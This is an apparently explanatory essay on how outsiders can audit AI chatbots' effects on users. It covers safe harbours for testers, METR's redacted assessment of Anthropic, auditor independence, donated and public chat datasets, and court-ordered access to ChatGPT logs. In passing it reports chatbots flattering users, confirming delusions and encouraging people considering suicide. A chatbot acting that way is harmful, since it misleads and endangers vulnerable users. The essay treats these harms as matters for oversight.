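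None of the four levels is enough to show that a chatbot changed people, because that requires a comparison group. Records from a large enough A/B test would give an auditor one, and surveying both groups would make the comparison much stronger.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At the time, researchers could query many of the models and sometimes fine-tune them (train them further on new examples), but often couldn't examine the filters around them. None of the developers shared information about trends in use. Access has since improved, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish such information regularly, though outsiders still have almost no access to the conversations behind it.

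### Account bans, costs and changing models

Researchers can do black-box testing without a provider's cooperation, but it can break the provider's terms of service. To test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, a researcher may have to pose as someone at risk hundreds of times, which looks like abuse of the service. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could suspend researchers' accounts for this kind of work and that few of them had an adequate appeals process.

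Providers have good reason to enforce their rules strictly, because they cannot see who is typing, and criminals would claim to be researchers if that were enough to avoid a ban. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately first. Providers could register researchers in advance, checking who they are without approving their questions. Harrington and Vermeulen also recommend fast appeals for researchers.

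In 2024 some researchers thought the existing safe harbours might be too weak to remove the fear of legal action. Companies had made these promises not to sue as part of schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, which suit security flaws better than a finding that a chatbot favours one political party. The Stanford transparency index now gives companies a point for disclosing their safe harbour policy. However, a company's promise does not bind prosecutors or third parties who might sue.

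Cost is easier to deal with. A thorough round of AI Watchman's prompts would cost a few thousand dollars, which is a lot for a doctoral student but very little for a regulator. Some developers subsidise researchers' access, but this lets them choose who can afford to do the work. A common fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose could pay for testing without giving companies that choice.

Unannounced model changes are a harder problem, because an update may fix a fault that is hurting people, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter, and that fix should not wait for a study to finish. But updates also make audits go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading companies at about two months, so an audit that takes three months may describe a model that few people still use. Companies could publish a dated list of changes at almost no cost.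 They could also keep old versions available to approved researchers, though storing and running them costs money.

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company wants evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

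Leaks are a realistic worry. A company can't take back a training method once a rival knows it, and an evaluator that works with several competitors is an attractive target. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models, and later tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses.

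Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026), for example, describes its six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions make it harder for companies to justify refusing all access, though leaks are still possible.

The trade-secret argument is also much stronger for some records than for others. A description of a new training method could save a competitor months of work, but a competitor would gain very little from learning the share of conversations in which a chatbot confirms a delusion, along with the classifier's error rates. Publishing those figures might embarrass the company or help someone sue it. Those are different reasons for secrecy, and they are weaker when the public may be at risk.

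Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing conversations, since removing names doesn't reliably hide who wrote them and each additional reader could leak them. A company that refuses to show these conversations to outsiders may be keeping a promise its users care about.

But checking a published figure can require far fewer conversations than producing it. Sharma and colleagues' figure for severe reality distortion potential is based on about 1,140 flagged conversations out of 1.5 million. If auditors read a random 400 of the flagged conversations, they could estimate the share flagged correctly to within about five percentage points. Those 400 are less than 0.03% of the original sample, and the auditors could read them on Anthropic's premises without taking copies. They would need a second sample to look for cases the classifier missed. Four hundred people would still lose some privacy without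 having agreed to it, but the estimate of a risk to millions would be much more reliable.

### What Anthropic redacted

An auditor who has seen the evidence may still be unable to publish it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information.

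METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a detailed example of how such control works. It covers how quickly Anthropic's research is advancing and how much AI contributes to that. It does not cover the social effects of Anthropic's models, but an audit of those effects could easily run into the same restrictions.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

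Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

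This reason is serious because an account of how one company doubled its speed would interest all its rivals. People who want AI development to slow down should be especially reluctant to see it published. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

Even so, outsiders cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its estimate. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are very uncertain about it. Another team with the same evidence might have reached a noticeably different estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

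The redactions did not prevent criticism. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, which someone with only the public version could not have established.

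Kalkar and colleagues' plan differs from what METR did mainly in that the oversight body would receive the unredacted report. Someone independent of both the company and the evaluator could then check the reasoning. The public would not necessarily get more evidence than METR gave it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators' judgments are not enough when a field has no settled methods. An accountant can reasonably give a short verdict because accountants agree on how to reach one. Cotra writes about the risk of humans losing control of AI, but methods for measuring influence are at a similarly early stage. An auditor who said that a chatbot "rarely" encouraged delusions would need to publish the figures behind that word, and Anthropic's reason for the METR redactions would not justify withholding them.

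### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

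METR's finances are less of a concern. It relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In a May review, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey on model use. This is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but weaker evidence about which questions it would think to ask. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and company staff often share friends and ideas about which risks matter, so both might overlook the same risks.

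A more direct problem arises when the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the AI company, and conceded when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is so large that one contract matters less to it than it would to a small evaluator, but its clients want AI, so it also has a reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

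Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Nobody could make OpenAI keep that promise. A voluntary audit can still find problems, but if the company dislikes the results, it can narrow the scope of the next one.

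### Ways round the provider

Researchers have several ways to study a chatbot without the provider's cooperation, and each leaves out different people.

| Route | Who is missing | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under a safe harbour | All ordinary users, since testers see only answers to their own questions | Almost none |
| Chats donated by users | People who don't volunteer, and chats that donors have deleted | Donors agree, but the relatives and colleagues they write about do not |
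| Public collections | People who would not accept publication, and most users of the main commercial apps | Permanent, because anyone can copy the chats and try to identify the writers |
| Court orders and subpoenas | Anyone outside the scope of the case | Users have no choice and may never find out |

Donated chats are the most promising of these for studying effects on individuals, because researchers can also ask donors what they believed before a conversation, whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. With permission, researchers could repeat the questions a year later.

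The main weakness of chat donation is scale. *Bowling with ChatGPT* had only 300 donors. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a study would need about 14,000 donors to find ten such people, and probably more, since people in crisis may be less willing or able to donate. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that developers support such collections or run them themselves. A button for sending chats to an approved study would help, as long as the company did not choose the studies.

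WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the best-known public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023, gathered through a free demonstration site and a site where people compare chatbots. Many of the users were presumably trying out models rather than relying on one in daily life. Anyone can download both collections and check published analyses against the full text.

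However, the mix of uses differs from Claude's, which can badly distort an estimate. Suppose a problem occurs in 8% of conversations about relationships and 0.5% of all others. If relationships make up 10% of a public collection, the overall rate is

10% × 8% + 90% × 0.5% = 1.25%

For a chatbot with only 3% of conversations about relationships, it would be

3% × 8% + 97% × 0.5% ≈ 0.73%

Researchers can correct for a skewed mix of topics if the provider publishes each topic's share of conversations, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly do. This doesn't correct for differences within a topic, such as when someone who knows that strangers will read the conversation may ask about a friend's relationship instead of his own. Researchers also cannot use old collections of conversations to learn how people respond to a chatbot that remembers them.

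The privacy risk of these collections can grow after release. People who agreed to publication in 2023 could not have known that AI agents would later be able to identify some anonymous interviewees, as Li showed with Anthropic's published transcripts. Withdrawing a dataset does not remove copies others have already downloaded.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can compel a company to hand over conversations that it would not share voluntarily. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to find out how the chatbot used their articles, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work.

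On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and come from consumer accounts, so the sample leaves out business and education customers.

OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant, and the publishers' lawyers would receive millions of strangers' chats in order to find them.

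The judges answered that twenty million conversations were a small fraction of the tens of billions OpenAI had kept, and that a protective order restricted access to the data. They added that conversations that copied no articles could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. A further argument for handing over the full sample also applies to checking classifiers. If OpenAI ran the search and released only the matches, nobody else could find out what the search had missed.

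The case had already affected users' privacy in another way. From May to September 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. A company may therefore be legally unable to keep its promise to delete conversations.

The sample would be very useful for studying influence. At the rate Anthropic reported, it would contain about 15,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential. But the publishers' lawyers obtained it for a copyright case, and the protective order doesn't allow them to share it with psychologists. Even if it did, nobody could ask the anonymous users what happened next. This route therefore greatly reduces users' privacy and adds very little to public knowledge of ChatGPT's effects.

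### The states' subpoena

An investigation into harm to users is closer to what monitoring requires. In June 2026 several American states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Critics had accused ChatGPT of encouraging people who were considering suicide or crime, and had questioned how OpenAI used health and other personal data. The company promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had protections in place.

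State attorneys general can use subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to obtain internal documents that no researcher could request. Unlike the publishers' lawyers, they work for the public. But investigators look for violations of the law, so they may concentrate on the worst cases and learn little about typical users. Their findings may also stay confidential unless they sue or publish a settlement.

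To judge ChatGPT's influence, investigators could ask OpenAI for the sample size and error rates behind its estimates of how many users are in distress, any later estimates it has not published, and the results of A/B tests that affected those numbers. These records would be the most useful, and they would not have to include any conversations.
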